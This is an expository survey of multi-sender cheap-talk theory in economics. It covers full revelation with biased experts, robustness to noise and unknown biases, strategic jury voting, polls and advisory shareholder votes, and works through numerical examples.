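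If expert 1's bias is (−1.1, 0), his ideal in state (1, 0), at the right-hand edge of the disc, is (−0.1, 0). The true state is farther from that ideal than any other point on the disc, so the decision-maker can deter him from lying only by choosing (1, 0). But if expert 2's bias points in a different direction from expert 1's, expert 2 would gain from that choice in some states near (1, 0), however small that bias is. This rules out exact revelation, but the decision-maker may lose very little when expert 2's bias is tiny.

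On a square, where each of two budgets can range from 0 to 1, full revelation is possible for biases of any size if they lie in the same quadrant, meaning that the experts never want to push the same budget in opposite directions. If both experts want both budgets higher, Ambrus and Takahashi have the decision-maker set both to 0 when the reports are inconsistent. A gentler response, following the lower report on each budget, also works because an expert who lies can then only lower the budgets he wants to raise.

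If the biases lie in different quadrants, full revelation fails once one expert's bias is larger than 1/2 on both budgets. Suppose that expert wants 0.6 more for each. In state (0, 0) he prefers every other action to the truth, so the decision maker can deter him from lying only by choosing (0, 0) whenever the other expert reports it. But the other expert wants less for at least one budget. When that budget should be slightly above zero and the other should be zero, he gains by reporting (0, 0).

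### Very large biases

An expert with a very large bias judges actions almost entirely by how far they go in the direction of his bias. The actions he prefers to the one that matches the true state form a circle so large that its edge is nearly straight where it crosses the set of possible states. His least preferred action is therefore the point in that set furthest in the opposite direction, whatever the true state is.

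Ambrus and Takahashi call two directions of bias similar if some possible state is furthest back along both. They prove that full revelation is possible for biases of every size if and only if the directions are similar. A sentence after the theorem in the published paper states the result backwards, but the theorem, its proof and the paper's examples are consistent with each other.

When the experts' biases point in similar directions, the decision maker can deter both from lying by choosing their shared worst point whenever their reports are inconsistent. When the directions are not similar, suppose each expert reports the state that is worst for the other. If expert 2's report is true, expert 1 has lied and gains from any action that is not one of his own worst points. If expert 1's report is true, expert 2 has lied and gains in the same way. Since the experts share no worst point, any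 action would benefit at least one of them if he were the one who lied.

A corner can be the worst point for many directions, but each point on the edge of a disc is the worst for only one. For each shape, the table shows which biases are similar and how often two randomly chosen directions would be similar.

| Possible states | Similar directions | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Line from 0 to 1 | Both up or both down | 1/2 |
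| Budget triangle | Both experts like the same corner least | About 1/3 |
| Square | Both in the same quadrant | 1/4 |
| Disc | Exactly the same | 0 |

Longer conversations don't solve the problem when biases are large. With several rounds of talk, a lie can lead to an unpredictable action, and experts with squared losses dislike risk. This can make full revelation possible when one round is not enough. But limits on the states also limit the risk, and an expert who is biased enough will accept it. For two experts with biases b and −b on a line from 0 to 1, one round of simultaneous reports is enough for full revelation up to b = 1/4. Ambrus and Takahashi's condition for longer talk implies that no number of rounds is enough once b exceeds about 0.56.

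Even without full revelation, two very biased experts can usually convey some information. Ambrus and Takahashi prove this for two or more issues under mild conditions on the prior, as long as the biases are not exactly opposite. Both experts then want to push the decision in some common direction, and along that direction the decision-maker can treat them as having like biases.

Suppose that every point on the square is equally likely and the biases are (10, 5) and (−10, 20). The experts disagree about the first budget, but both want a higher total. The decision-maker asks each expert for the total and splits the lower reported total equally between the budgets. Neither expert gains by lying, so she learns the total exactly. Her expected loss over the two budgets falls from 0.167 to 0.083. If she consulted either expert alone about only one budget, he would reveal nothing, because each expert's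 bias on each budget is far larger than 1/4.

### Bounds or dimensions?

Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that whether full revelation is possible depends more on limits on the possible states than on the number of issues. When the states are bounded, similar biases always allow full revelation and dissimilar ones allow it only if they are small enough, whether there is one issue or many. When the states are unbounded, full revelation is always possible, even on a single issue. Battaglini found a contrast between one issue and several partly because he compared a bounded line with an unbounded plane.

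This is right about whether a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but the number of issues still affects how believable the equilibrium is. Battaglini's decision-maker never has to interpret inconsistent reports on an unbounded plane, whereas on an unbounded line with opposed experts she has to react sharply to small disagreements. Ambrus and Takahashi share this concern and show that requiring small disagreements to have small effects rules out many of the fully revealing equilibria on bounded sets.

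Whether a set counts as bounded also depends partly on how the problem is described. A share strictly between 0 and 1 can be restated as the logarithm of its odds, which can be any real number. The game is unchanged, but a constant bias in the share becomes a bias that grows without limit as the share approaches 0 or 1. Battaglini's theorem therefore requires both unlimited states and biases that are constant across them.

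### One very biased expert

Suppose a single expert wants more spent on roads but has no bias about flood defences. If reporting a greater need for flood defences also leads the decision-maker to spend more on roads, the expert will exaggerate that need. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that this severely limits what a very biased expert can reveal.

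Suppose the right budgets for flood defences and roads are both between 0 and 1, and every flood budget y is equally likely. The right roads budget is 0.3 + 0.4y on average, so places that need more flood defences also tend to need more roads. The decision-maker asks the expert only whether y is above 1/2. If he says "high", she spends 0.75 on flood defences and 0.6 on roads. If he says "low", she spends 0.25 and 0.4.

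When y is below 1/2, falsely saying "high" gets him 0.2 more for roads. If the true roads budget is x and his bias on roads is b, the lie reduces his loss on roads by 0.4(x + b − 0.5) and raises his loss on flood defences by 0.5 − y. With b = 3, he gains at least 1 on roads and loses at most 0.5 on flood defences, so he says "high" in every state and she learns nothing.

Levy and Razin begin with an expert who compares messages by their effect on roads and considers flood defences only to break ties. Every message such an expert is willing to send must lead to the same roads budget. If the two issues are unrelated, he can still report the flood budget exactly. If they are related, each message must cover a range of flood budgets over which the average need for roads equals its overall average.

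This limits how many messages he can use. The limit depends on the curve showing the average need for roads at each level of flood need. In every range covered by a message, the curve must cross the overall average at least once, because otherwise the need for roads would be above or below average throughout that range. If the curve crosses the average k times, the expert can bring about at most k different actions. A curve that rises steadily crosses only once, so he reveals nothing.

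Levy and Razin's (2007) *Supplement to “On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk”* extends the limit to ordinary preferences, such as squared losses, when the bias is large. Other actions may still occur, but their total probability approaches zero as the bias grows.

### How fragile are the exceptions?

A very biased expert can sometimes answer one question honestly. Suppose the quarter of places with the lowest flood needs and the quarter with the highest both need an average of 0.6 for roads, while the rest need 0.4. She spends 0.5 on roads whether he says that y is above or below 1/2, so he has no reason to lie, however large his bias.

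But if the places with the highest flood needs require 0.64 for roads instead of 0.6, saying "high" brings 0.52 for roads and saying "low" brings 0.5. An expert with a bias of 14 will say "high" in every state to get the extra 0.02. Moving the dividing line to about 0.45 would make the roads budgets equal again, but the flood budgets would then be 0.23 and 0.73. An expert who knew that y was 0.46 would say "low" when he was supposed to say "high", because 0.46 is closer to 0.23 than to 0.73.

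Informative messages thus have to meet two separate requirements, and normally no dividing line meets both. In a 2004 working paper, Levy and Razin use this to argue that a sufficiently biased expert almost never reveals anything. They later published a weaker claim, the limit of k actions.

This seems to conflict with Chakraborty and Harbaugh's finding that an expert can rank issues honestly whatever his bias. Their ranking relies on symmetry between the issues, but Ambrus and Takahashi point out that it generally survives small departures from symmetry. Both results can hold because a small enough asymmetry does little harm when the bias is fixed. In the example above, an expert with a bias of 1 would be tempted to lie only when y was within about 0.06 of the dividing line. If the asymmetry is fixed instead, a large enough bias makes the expert's answers worthless.

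The same pattern holds on the square when every state is equally likely and the expert has the same bias on both issues. If he cares equally about the issues, he can reveal the exact difference between them, whatever his bias. Levy and Razin find that if he cares even slightly more about one issue, he reveals nothing once his bias is large enough. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's limits on how unequally he can care about the issues therefore tighten towards equality as his bias grows.

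At moderate biases, combining issues helps even without exact symmetry. Levy and Razin compute an example on the square for an expert with biases of 0.4 and 0.3. If consulted about only one issue, he would reveal nothing, because both biases are above 1/4. When the decision-maker consults him about both together, he can choose between two messages, which lead to the actions (0.754, 0.254) and (0.400, 0.596). Each message gets him more on one issue but less on the other. Her expected loss falls from 0.167 to 0.118, and small changes in the biases or the prior do not destroy this equilibrium.

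A second expert who knows the exact state removes the link between the issues. Levy and Razin also apply their argument to several experts with imperfect information. If the second expert has only a rough idea of the right roads budget, the decision-maker will refine that estimate using the first expert's report about floods, which gives the first expert a reason to exaggerate again.

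## Mistaken experts and unknown biases, 2002–2019

Most fully revealing equilibria rely on the assumption that both experts see the state exactly. If experts sometimes misread it, honest experts will sometimes disagree. Because mismatched reports then occur in equilibrium, the decision-maker must use Bayes' rule to interpret them and can no longer adopt whatever belief would deter a liar.

### When a mismatch may be an honest mistake

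In 2002 Battaglini tested equilibria by supposing that each expert sees the true state with high probability and otherwise sees a random number unrelated to it. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, call this replacement noise. An equilibrium passes if, when the experts' reports conflict, the decision-maker holds beliefs that she could hold if such errors were possible but very rare.

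If both experts honestly report what they see and their reports differ, probably only one of them has made a mistake, since two mistakes at once are much rarer than one. The state is therefore almost certainly one of the two reported numbers, and the decision maker's best action is a weighted average of them. When the experts have opposing biases and their reports are close, any such average can reward one of the two possible lies, as with the reports of 0.6 and 0.5. According to Ambrus and Lu, Battaglini proved that if opposing biases exceed some threshold, no fully revealing equilibrium on a single issue passes the test, however large the range of states.

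The same problem arises when the experts are biased in the same direction. The lower-report rule works only if the decision maker believes that the higher report is exaggerated. But if two honest experts are equally prone to error and report 0.4 and 0.6, her best action is 0.5. An expert who knows that she averages the reports can raise the action by exaggerating.

Battaglini's construction for several issues passes this test because every pair of reports describes a possible state. In 2004 he also found full revelation in a model where both experts always see the state with some error. Ambrus and Lu point out that this result relies on a diffuse prior, under which every point in an unlimited space is equally likely, and does not extend to an ordinary probability distribution. With an ordinary prior, the decision-maker would use one expert's report to correct the other's imprecise report,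 which gives the first expert a reason to exaggerate, as Levy and Razin found.

### Small errors with large effects

Ambrus and Takahashi use a test that doesn't require working out beliefs about errors. An equilibrium is continuous on the diagonal if, as the states that the two experts observe both approach θ, the receiver's action approaches the one she takes when both observe θ. In such an equilibrium, small errors do little harm even if everyone wrongly believes that the experts are infallible. They also show that, under fairly strong conditions, beliefs derived from models with vanishing errors lead to such equilibria.

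If the set of states has a smooth edge, the continuity test can rule out full revelation however small the biases are. Suppose, for example, that the possible budgets form a disc of radius 1 centred on (1, 1). Expert 1 wants 0.1 more for roads and expert 2 wants 0.1 more for flood defences. Without the test, full revelation is possible because neither bias is longer than 1.

Suppose two states are very close together on the lower left edge, near (0.29, 0.29). Expert 1 reports the one with more for roads, and expert 2 reports the one with more for flood defences. To deter both with a small adjustment, the decision-maker would have to choose the lower figure for each budget, but that point is outside the disc. The nearest action that works is about (0.39, 0.39). It gives each expert the extra 0.1 he wants but also 0.1 too much on the other budget, so neither gains by lying. Each budget has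 to jump by about 0.1 however close the reports are.

Ambrus and Takahashi prove that this happens on every bounded two-dimensional set with a smooth edge unless the biases point in exactly the same direction. On a square, it happens whenever one expert wants more for both budgets and the other wants less for at least one. Partial revelation is much less fragile. If there are two or more issues and the biases are not exactly opposite, some informative equilibrium passes the test under mild conditions, no matter how large the biases are.

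### Nearly full revelation from two vague reports

Battaglini's negative result for a single issue applies only to exact revelation of the state. Ambrus and Lu showed that two experts can come arbitrarily close to exact revelation, even with replacement noise, if the range of states is large enough relative to their biases.

Their construction divides the range into blocks and each block into cells. For example, if states run from 0 to 1 and there are ten blocks of ten cells, each cell is 0.01 wide. Expert 1 reports the cell's position within its block. Expert 2 adds that position to the block's number, subtracts 1, subtracts another 10 if the result is above 10, and reports the final number. A state of 0.437 is in the fourth cell of the fifth block, so expert 1 says 4 and expert 2 says 8. Each of the 100 possible pairs of reports identifies one cell, and the decision-maker chooses its midpoint.

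| Expert 1 says | Expert 2 says | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.535 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.335 |

The first row shows honest reports and the others show the smallest changes that one lie can produce. Since a lie moves the action by at least 0.09, an expert with a bias of up to 0.04 in either direction tells the truth. The decision-maker's expected loss is below 0.00001, whereas with only one expert with a bias of 0.04 it would be 0.013.

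Either report alone reveals little about the state. A report of 4 from expert 1 shows only that the state is in one of ten thin strips spread across the range. Every pair of reports is consistent with some state, so off-path beliefs don't matter. Rare replacement errors only slightly change the receiver's best response to each pair, so experts who strictly prefer to tell the truth still do.

The construction needs biases that are small relative to the range. With biases of 1/12 on a range from 0 to 1, it fails for any number of blocks. If the range grows while the biases stay fixed, the cells can become as narrow as desired, but they always have some width, so the result does not contradict Battaglini's. Ambrus and Lu present the construction mainly as a procedure that a decision-maker could propose, because the code has no natural connection to the question.

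### Experts who see slightly different things

Under replacement noise, both experts normally see exactly the same number. This is unusual, because two measurements of the same quantity usually differ a little. Ambrus and Lu call such errors continuous noise and show that it can make the block construction unravel.

Expert 1 should switch from saying 4 to saying 5, and expert 2 from 8 to 9, at a reading of 0.44. Suppose expert 1 has a bias of 0.04 and a reading of almost exactly 0.44. Expert 2 is about equally likely to say 8 or 9. If expert 1 says 4, the action will be 0.435 or 0.535. If he says 5, it will be 0.345 or 0.445. He wants an action of about 0.48, so he prefers to say 4, even when his reading is slightly above 0.44. If expert 2 foresees this, he will keep saying 8 slightly above 0.44 to match him. That gives expert 1 a reason to delay his switch further, so the agreed boundary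 no longer holds.

Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies:

- An impartial mediator collects both readings privately and passes them on if they are compatible. Otherwise, the mediator sends the decision-maker a false pair of readings, chosen at random in a way that gives any liar an infinite expected loss. This requires an unlimited range of states.
- The experts speak in two public rounds. Expert 1 first announces where the boundaries will be, choosing them so that all the readings his colleague might have fall in one cell. Both then report as before. This works on a large bounded range but requires stronger assumptions about the errors.

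They leave open how much two experts can reveal in a single round with a particular form of continuous noise.

### Equilibria that survive every small error

A decision-maker may not know what form the experts' errors take. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) studies a single issue and looks for equilibria in which everyone's original strategy remains nearly optimal under any sufficiently small noise in the experts' readings of the state, even if the players disagree about the form of that noise. An equilibrium is robust if it survives when every reading is certain to be close to the state, and strongly robust if it also survives when a reading may occasionally be far off. Lu also requires that, in a robust equilibrium, a slight change in the decision-maker's response to unexpected reports must not tempt anyone to lie.

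This last condition excludes the lower-report rule, under which an expert is no worse off for exaggerating. If the decision-maker responded to reports of 0.40 and 0.41 with 0.401 instead of 0.40, an expert with an upward bias would strictly prefer to exaggerate.

Only what Lu calls coordination-free equilibria survive, apart from coincidental combinations of preferences and priors. In these equilibria, the reports together reveal an interval, and only one expert changes his message at each boundary. He must be indifferent between the actions on either side, like a lone expert in Crawford and Sobel's model. The other sends the same message on both sides, so he doesn't need to guess which side his colleague's reading is on.

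With a uniform state and squared losses, if the upward expert marks the boundary between two intervals, the second is longer than the first by four times his bias. If the downward expert marks it, the second is shorter by four times the size of his bias. For biases of 1/12 and −1/12, the best equilibrium of this kind has five intervals. The upward expert marks the breaks at 1/15 and 8/15, and the downward expert marks those at 7/15 and 14/15. The decision-maker's expected loss is 0.0107, compared with 0.0278 with one expert and zero in the fully revealing equilibrium that relies on extreme reactions.

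Lu also proves that the number of intervals can't exceed the length of the range divided by the size of the smallest bias. With biases of 0.04 on a range from 0 to 1, the limit is 25 intervals, but the block construction distinguishes 100 cells.

The two results differ because they assume different kinds of error. Under replacement noise, an expert near a boundary can be almost sure that his colleague has seen exactly the same state, so both can switch messages at the same point. Lu allows errors that leave the expert unsure which side of the boundary his colleague's reading is on. Lu says that if replacement noise were the only possibility, the block construction would survive even if the players disagreed about the noise. For most human experts, small differences in judgement seem more common than perfect agreement interrupted by random errors, so Lu's limit looks like the better guide.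 But his test is demanding, because it rejects an equilibrium that fails under any one form of small noise, even if the actual noise would not break it.

The test also restores some advice about choosing experts that simultaneous full revelation had overturned. With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the decision-maker again does best relying on the first expert alone. If she can choose two experts from a pool and the range is long, she should take the least biased one in each direction. Her loss then approaches (2/3)(b₁ + |b₂|)² as the range grows, whereas it grows without limit if both experts are biased in the same direction. Adding more experts from the pool brings only modest gains.

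Still, a smaller bias can leave the decision maker worse off. When one expert has a bias of 0.075, changing the other's from −0.0525 to −0.05 raises the decision maker's loss from 0.008321 to 0.008333, because the intervals fit the range less well. Lu expects his approach to exclude much less when there are several issues, because the lines where the two experts switch messages can then cross at a point without requiring the experts to coordinate.

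### When the biases are unknown

In the models so far, everyone knows the experts' biases, and Battaglini's construction uses them to decide what to ask each expert. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, assume instead that each expert privately knows his own bias. The decision-maker knows only a cone of possible biases, a range of directions in which the bias can be of any size. The set of available actions is convex, so any mixture of two available actions is also available.

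To deter an expert with bias b from lying in state θ, however large that bias may be, the decision-maker must respond with an action y that satisfies

b·y ≤ b·θ

When the reports differ, her response must satisfy this condition both for every possible bias of expert 1, with θ set to expert 2's report, and for every possible bias of expert 2, with θ set to expert 1's report.

Meyer and colleagues propose a response called the min rule. In the earlier example, the experts want to move the budgets for roads and flood defences in the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Now the sizes of their biases are unknown, and budgets cannot be negative. Each expert reports both budgets. Suppose expert 1 reports (3, 5) and expert 2 reports (9, 1). Battaglini's construction would then give an impossible flood budget of −1. Under the min rule, the decision-maker takes the lower of the two roads budgets, 3, and the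 lower of the two totals, 8, and chooses (3, 5). Expert 1 wants a higher roads budget and expert 2 wants a higher total, but a lie can only lower these figures or leave them unchanged.

The min rule works only if the resulting action is always available. Meyer and colleagues give a geometric test for this, called the local deterrence condition. It uses the direction pointing straight inwards from each smooth point on the edge of the set of actions. With two issues and known bias directions, full revelation is possible exactly when none of these inward directions lies strictly between the two experts' bias directions. If one does, any small available move from that point takes the action further in at least one expert's direction, so the decision-maker cannot deter both.

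When neither budget can be negative, the arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neither lies strictly between the bias directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the example passes the test. On a disc the arrows point in every direction, so any two biases that are not parallel fail the test.

If the directions are uncertain too, the decision-maker applies the same test to the two possible directions that are furthest apart. If both experts' directions could be anywhere from (1, 0) to (1, 1), she can use the same min rule. But if expert 1's direction might be (1, −0.1), so that he wants slightly less for flood defences, the direction (1, 0) falls strictly inside the range and full revelation becomes impossible. With three or more issues, checking the extreme directions is not enough. Under technical conditions, full revelation is then possible only if it would be possible for every pair of known directions in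 the combined cone.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that, if the combined cone has finitely many extreme directions and full revelation is possible, then it is also possible with small responses to small disagreements. Suppose a distant action deters both experts. Since only directions matter, the decision maker can move a short way from the reports towards that action and still deter them. Convexity guarantees that the intermediate actions are available. The proof uses equilibria in which her response doesn't depend on who sent which report, but this restriction excludes very few cases.

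This is consistent with Ambrus and Takahashi's result for the disc, where small biases allow full revelation but only with sudden jumps. The two papers' definitions of robustness are equivalent for known biases, but Meyer and colleagues allow biases of any size. In the disc example, the decision-maker deterred both experts by choosing (0.39, 0.39), which worked because she knew that each wanted only 0.1 more. An expert who wanted 10 more would welcome that action. Once biases can be that large, the disc doesn't allow full revelation, so the theorem doesn't imply that robust revelation is possible there.

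Knowing the sizes of the biases therefore helps less than it seems to. In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer and colleagues showed that with two issues and known sizes, robust full revelation is possible only if full revelation would also be possible for arbitrarily large biases.

However, their idea of robustness is weaker than Lu's. They require small mistakes to have small effects but assume that nobody expects mistakes. If the decision-maker knew that honest experts often disagreed slightly, she would want to average their reports instead of always taking the lower figure, which would give the experts a reason to exaggerate again.

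### Joint lies and monotonic reports

A rule that deters each expert from lying alone may fail if the experts lie together. Meyer and colleagues show that, with two issues and biases that can be arbitrarily large, the min rule is collusion-proof in Battaglini's sense whenever some other fully revealing equilibrium is. In state (3, 5), for example, the experts' informal deal to obtain (4, 5.5) breaks down under the min rule, as it does in Battaglini's construction.

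A stricter standard requires that no group of experts can make all its members better off by changing their reports together, even if they can make a binding agreement. In *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, a preliminary draft, Lu (2018) finds equilibria that meet this standard when there is a single issue. In a monotonic equilibrium, each expert's messages never fall as the state rises, and the decision-maker's action rises whenever any expert sends a higher message. Lu justifies this with the possibility of misunderstanding. If the decision-maker hears an unexpected combination of messages, she may have mistaken a high one for a low one or the reverse, so she chooses an action in between.

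Every monotonic equilibrium is coordination-free. If the experts can be ranked by bias, those who want higher actions mark the boundaries between low states, and those who want lower actions do so between high states. An expert is therefore informative when his report goes against his bias.

For biases of 1/12 and −1/12, the best monotonic equilibrium has breaks at 2/9 and 7/9, the same as when Krishna and Morgan's experts each answered one yes-or-no question. Suppose the upward expert says 0 if the state is below 2/9 and 1 if it is above, and the downward expert does the same with 7/9. The decision-maker adds the two numbers and chooses 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9 for a sum of 0, 1 or 2. In a middle state, the upward expert is already saying 1 and the downward expert 0. If only one of them changes his message, the action moves in the direction he dislikes, and if both do, the sum is still 1.

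Her expected loss is 0.0161, compared with 0.0107 in the best coordination-free equilibrium. The gap widens on longer ranges. In a monotonic equilibrium, the intervals can grow and then shrink only once, so those in the middle become very long. Her loss therefore increases without limit as the range grows, even when the experts have opposing biases.

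## Many people who each know a little: juries and polls, 1996–2025

Jurors, poll respondents and shareholders usually know much less about the state than Lu's experts, who observe it with only small errors. Each has one weak piece of evidence, so even honest people often disagree, and the decision-maker can't catch a liar by comparing reports. She has to combine their evidence, which works only if they report it honestly.

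The classic argument for asking many people is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter has independent evidence that is right more than half the time and votes accordingly, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. When each voter's evidence is 80% accurate, the majority among eleven voters is right 98.8% of the time.

### A vote matters only when the others are split

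The theorem assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that voting this way may not be an equilibrium, even when everyone wants the right answer. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, that is, when the other votes are balanced so that it decides the outcome. A rational voter should therefore ask what the state probably is if the others have voted that way.

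For example, three engineers vote by majority on whether to scrap a part that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each runs a separate test, which gives an alarm for 90% of faulty parts and 40% of sound ones. After one alarm, the part is 2.25 times as likely to be faulty as sound, and after one all-clear, it is 6 times as likely to be sound as faulty.

Suppose an engineer gets an alarm and the other two vote honestly. His vote matters only if one of them got an alarm and the other an all-clear. In that case, the two alarms and one all-clear give odds of 2.25 × 2.25 / 6, or 0.84 to 1, that the part is faulty. He should therefore vote "sound", although his own test suggests a fault and all three engineers want the same thing.

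### Twelve jurors and a unanimous verdict

Honest voting fails more severely when conviction requires unanimity. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) challenged the common belief that requiring unanimity protects innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go free.

A jury of twelve is trying a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately gets a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is right 80% of the time. The jurors vote without talking, and each wants to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%.

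A juror with an innocent signal can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are voting honestly, he can infer eleven guilty signals. Each multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and his own signal divides them by 4, so the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. He should vote guilty despite his own signal, so honest voting is not an equilibrium.

The jurors can't all ignore their signals either, because eleven automatic guilty votes would tell a juror nothing, and he would go back to relying on his own signal. In the equilibrium where all jurors behave alike, those with guilty signals vote guilty, and those with innocent signals vote guilty with some probability s. They are willing to randomise only if eleven guilty votes and one innocent signal put the probability of guilt at exactly 90%, which means odds of 9 to 1:

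¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2s) / (0.2 + 0.8s)]¹¹ = 9

The solution is s = 0.58, so jurors vote against an innocent signal more often than not. The table compares the resulting errors with those from other juries:

| Jury | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 jurors, unanimity, honest votes (not an equilibrium) | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| 12 jurors, unanimity, equilibrium | 0.7% | 65% |
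| 6 jurors, unanimity, equilibrium | 0.5% | 61% |
| 12 jurors, 7 votes needed to convict, honest votes (an equilibrium) | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Under the unanimity rule, strategic voting makes wrongful convictions more than a million times as likely, but without it the jury would acquit nearly every guilty defendant. Voting strategically therefore brings the jurors closer to what they all want. Under the seven-vote rule, they can just vote according to their signals. A pivotal juror then knows that the others have six guilty signals and five innocent ones, so his own signal determines which verdict he prefers.

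Doubling the jury from six to twelve makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely, because each juror gives his own signal less weight when a unanimous vote involves more people. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with jury size.

The jury has other equilibria. If everyone always votes innocent, no single vote can change the verdict, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. In another equilibrium, three jurors vote honestly and the other nine always vote guilty. The jury then convicts 0.8% of innocent defendants and acquits 49% of guilty ones. The jurors prefer this to the equilibrium in the table, but they would have to agree beforehand on which three vote honestly.

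Real jurors deliberate before they vote, and they may not think about pivotal votes. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested whether voters do think about them, using groups of three and six under majority rule and unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own signals, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted group decisions less accurately.

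Juries differ from cheap talk in an important way because the law commits the court to the outcome of the vote. A judge free to convict after eleven guilty votes and one innocent vote would often want to, and the jurors would then reason differently.

### How many poll respondents will be honest?

Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, study a policymaker who conducts a nonbinding poll of constituents with different information and ideologies before she decides. They find that everyone can be truthful in a small poll but not in a large one.

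The limit is easy to derive when the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each respondent's evidence is "yes" with probability θ and "no" otherwise. If n people answer honestly and k of them say yes, the policymaker's best action is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One false "yes" therefore raises the action by d = 1/(n + 2). Consider a respondent whose evidence is "no" and who wants an action b above the state. If he is honest, he expects the action to be right for the policymaker on average, and so too low for him by b. A lie changes his expected loss by

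d² − 2bd

He tells the truth if this is not negative, which requires b ≤ d/2. Honesty by all n respondents is therefore an equilibrium only if every bias, in either direction, is at most

1 / (2(n + 2))

Setting n = 1 and n = 2 gives the limits of 1/6 and 1/8 found earlier for one and two experts with signals of this kind. With a bias of 0.05, at most eight people can be truthful. If a ninth were added, each answer would have so little effect that all nine could safely exaggerate.

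| Honest respondents | Largest bias at which all are honest | Policymaker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 998 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

With n honest respondents, the decision maker's loss is 1/(6(n + 2)). Eight honest respondents with a bias of 0.05 leave her with a loss of about 0.017, close to the 0.016 she would get from one expert who has the same bias, knows the state exactly, and reports which of three intervals it lies in.

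Opposing biases don't help here, because a respondent's calculation depends on how far his own answer moves the action, and it is the same whether the other honest respondents are biased in his direction or the opposite one.

### What a larger poll can still do

If the policymaker polls a thousand people who all have a bias of 0.05, there is still an equilibrium in which eight are honest and she ignores the rest. For this to work, everyone has to know which eight she will listen to.

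A larger sample is much more useful to a policymaker if some of the people in it share her aims. Morgan and Stocken show that a large poll can then reveal everything the respondents know, because they sort themselves into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who do not. The poll cannot reveal everything if the policymaker's ideology is too far from her constituents'.

Suppose half of the population is unbiased, a quarter has a bias of 0.05 and a quarter has a bias of −0.05. The policymaker polls a thousand people chosen at random and doesn't know their individual biases. The unbiased respondents tell the truth, since they want what she wants. The others always say "yes" or always say "no", because in a poll this large a bias of about 0.002 is enough to make lying worthwhile.

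The expected share of "yes" answers is then 0.25 + θ/2, so the policymaker can subtract 0.25 from the observed share and double the result. If the state is 0.8, about 65% of respondents say yes. A pollster who treated the answers as truthful would report 65% with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The correct estimate is 80%, with a margin of 6 points. Morgan and Stocken likewise criticize ordinary polling statistics for giving biased estimates and the wrong margin of error when people answer strategically, and they construct estimators that allow for this.

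The policymaker's expected loss in this example is about 0.0009, compared with 0.017 from eight honest respondents, and it approaches zero as the sample grows. But she needs to know what share of people are biased in each direction. If she wrongly believed that "always yes" respondents made up 30% of the population and "always no" respondents 20%, she would estimate 0.7 instead of 0.8, and polling more people would not correct the error.

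### Advisory votes

Many votes are only advisory. Shareholders may vote on an acquisition, for example, but the manager can ignore the vote. Levit and Malenko modelled such votes in 2011, and Battaglini used a similar model for petitions and protests in 2017. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Chen (2025) sets out their common result and shows that it depends on everyone agreeing about what to do once the state is known.

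Suppose an acquisition is either good or bad. Each shareholder gets a favourable signal with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. A shareholder gains 1 from a good acquisition and loses 1 from a bad one. The manager also loses 1 from a bad one but gains t > 1 from a good one. She therefore goes ahead if the odds that it is good exceed 1 to t, while the shareholders want her to go ahead only if the odds are better than even.

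The manager sees the number of approvals and decides. With one approval fewer than the minimum that persuades her, the odds must be below 1 to t. If a shareholder with a favourable signal has the pivotal vote, he has the same information as the manager would have at that lower number, except that his favourable signal replaces one rejection. When everyone votes honestly, this replacement multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 = 16. He wants to approve only if the resulting odds are at least even, so t can't be above 16.

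When t is below 16, there is an equilibrium in which a large number of shareholders vote almost honestly and the manager learns whether the acquisition is good. When t is above 16, the only equilibrium is babbling, however many shareholders vote.

Chen adds a third possibility, a middling acquisition that the manager wants but the shareholders don't, perhaps because she enjoys running a bigger company. If many shareholders voted informatively, she would go ahead whenever there were more approvals than a bad acquisition would be likely to get. If a shareholder's vote were pivotal, the acquisition would then almost certainly be bad or middling. Each shareholder would therefore vote against it even after a favourable signal.

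Votes can influence the manager only if each conveys very little information. In any informative equilibrium with many shareholders, those with unfavourable signals always vote to reject, and those with favourable signals nearly always do too. The expected number of approvals stays below a fixed limit however many people vote, and a few approvals are enough to persuade the manager to go ahead. Only a unanimous or nearly unanimous rejection stops the acquisition, so the manager follows something close to the jury's unanimity rule, though no one imposed it.

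A rejection now carries almost no information, so replacing it with a favourable signal multiplies the odds by only about 4. If t is between 4 and 16, the manager would learn everything if middling acquisitions were impossible, but even a tiny probability of one leaves only babbling once enough shareholders vote. If t is below 4 and middling acquisitions are rare enough, the votes convey some information, but the probability that the manager misjudges a good or bad acquisition does not fall to zero as the number of voters grows.

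This sudden collapse applies to very large groups. With a fixed number of shareholders, a small enough chance of disagreement should change little, so in practice the effect depends on how large the group is relative to how rare disagreement is.

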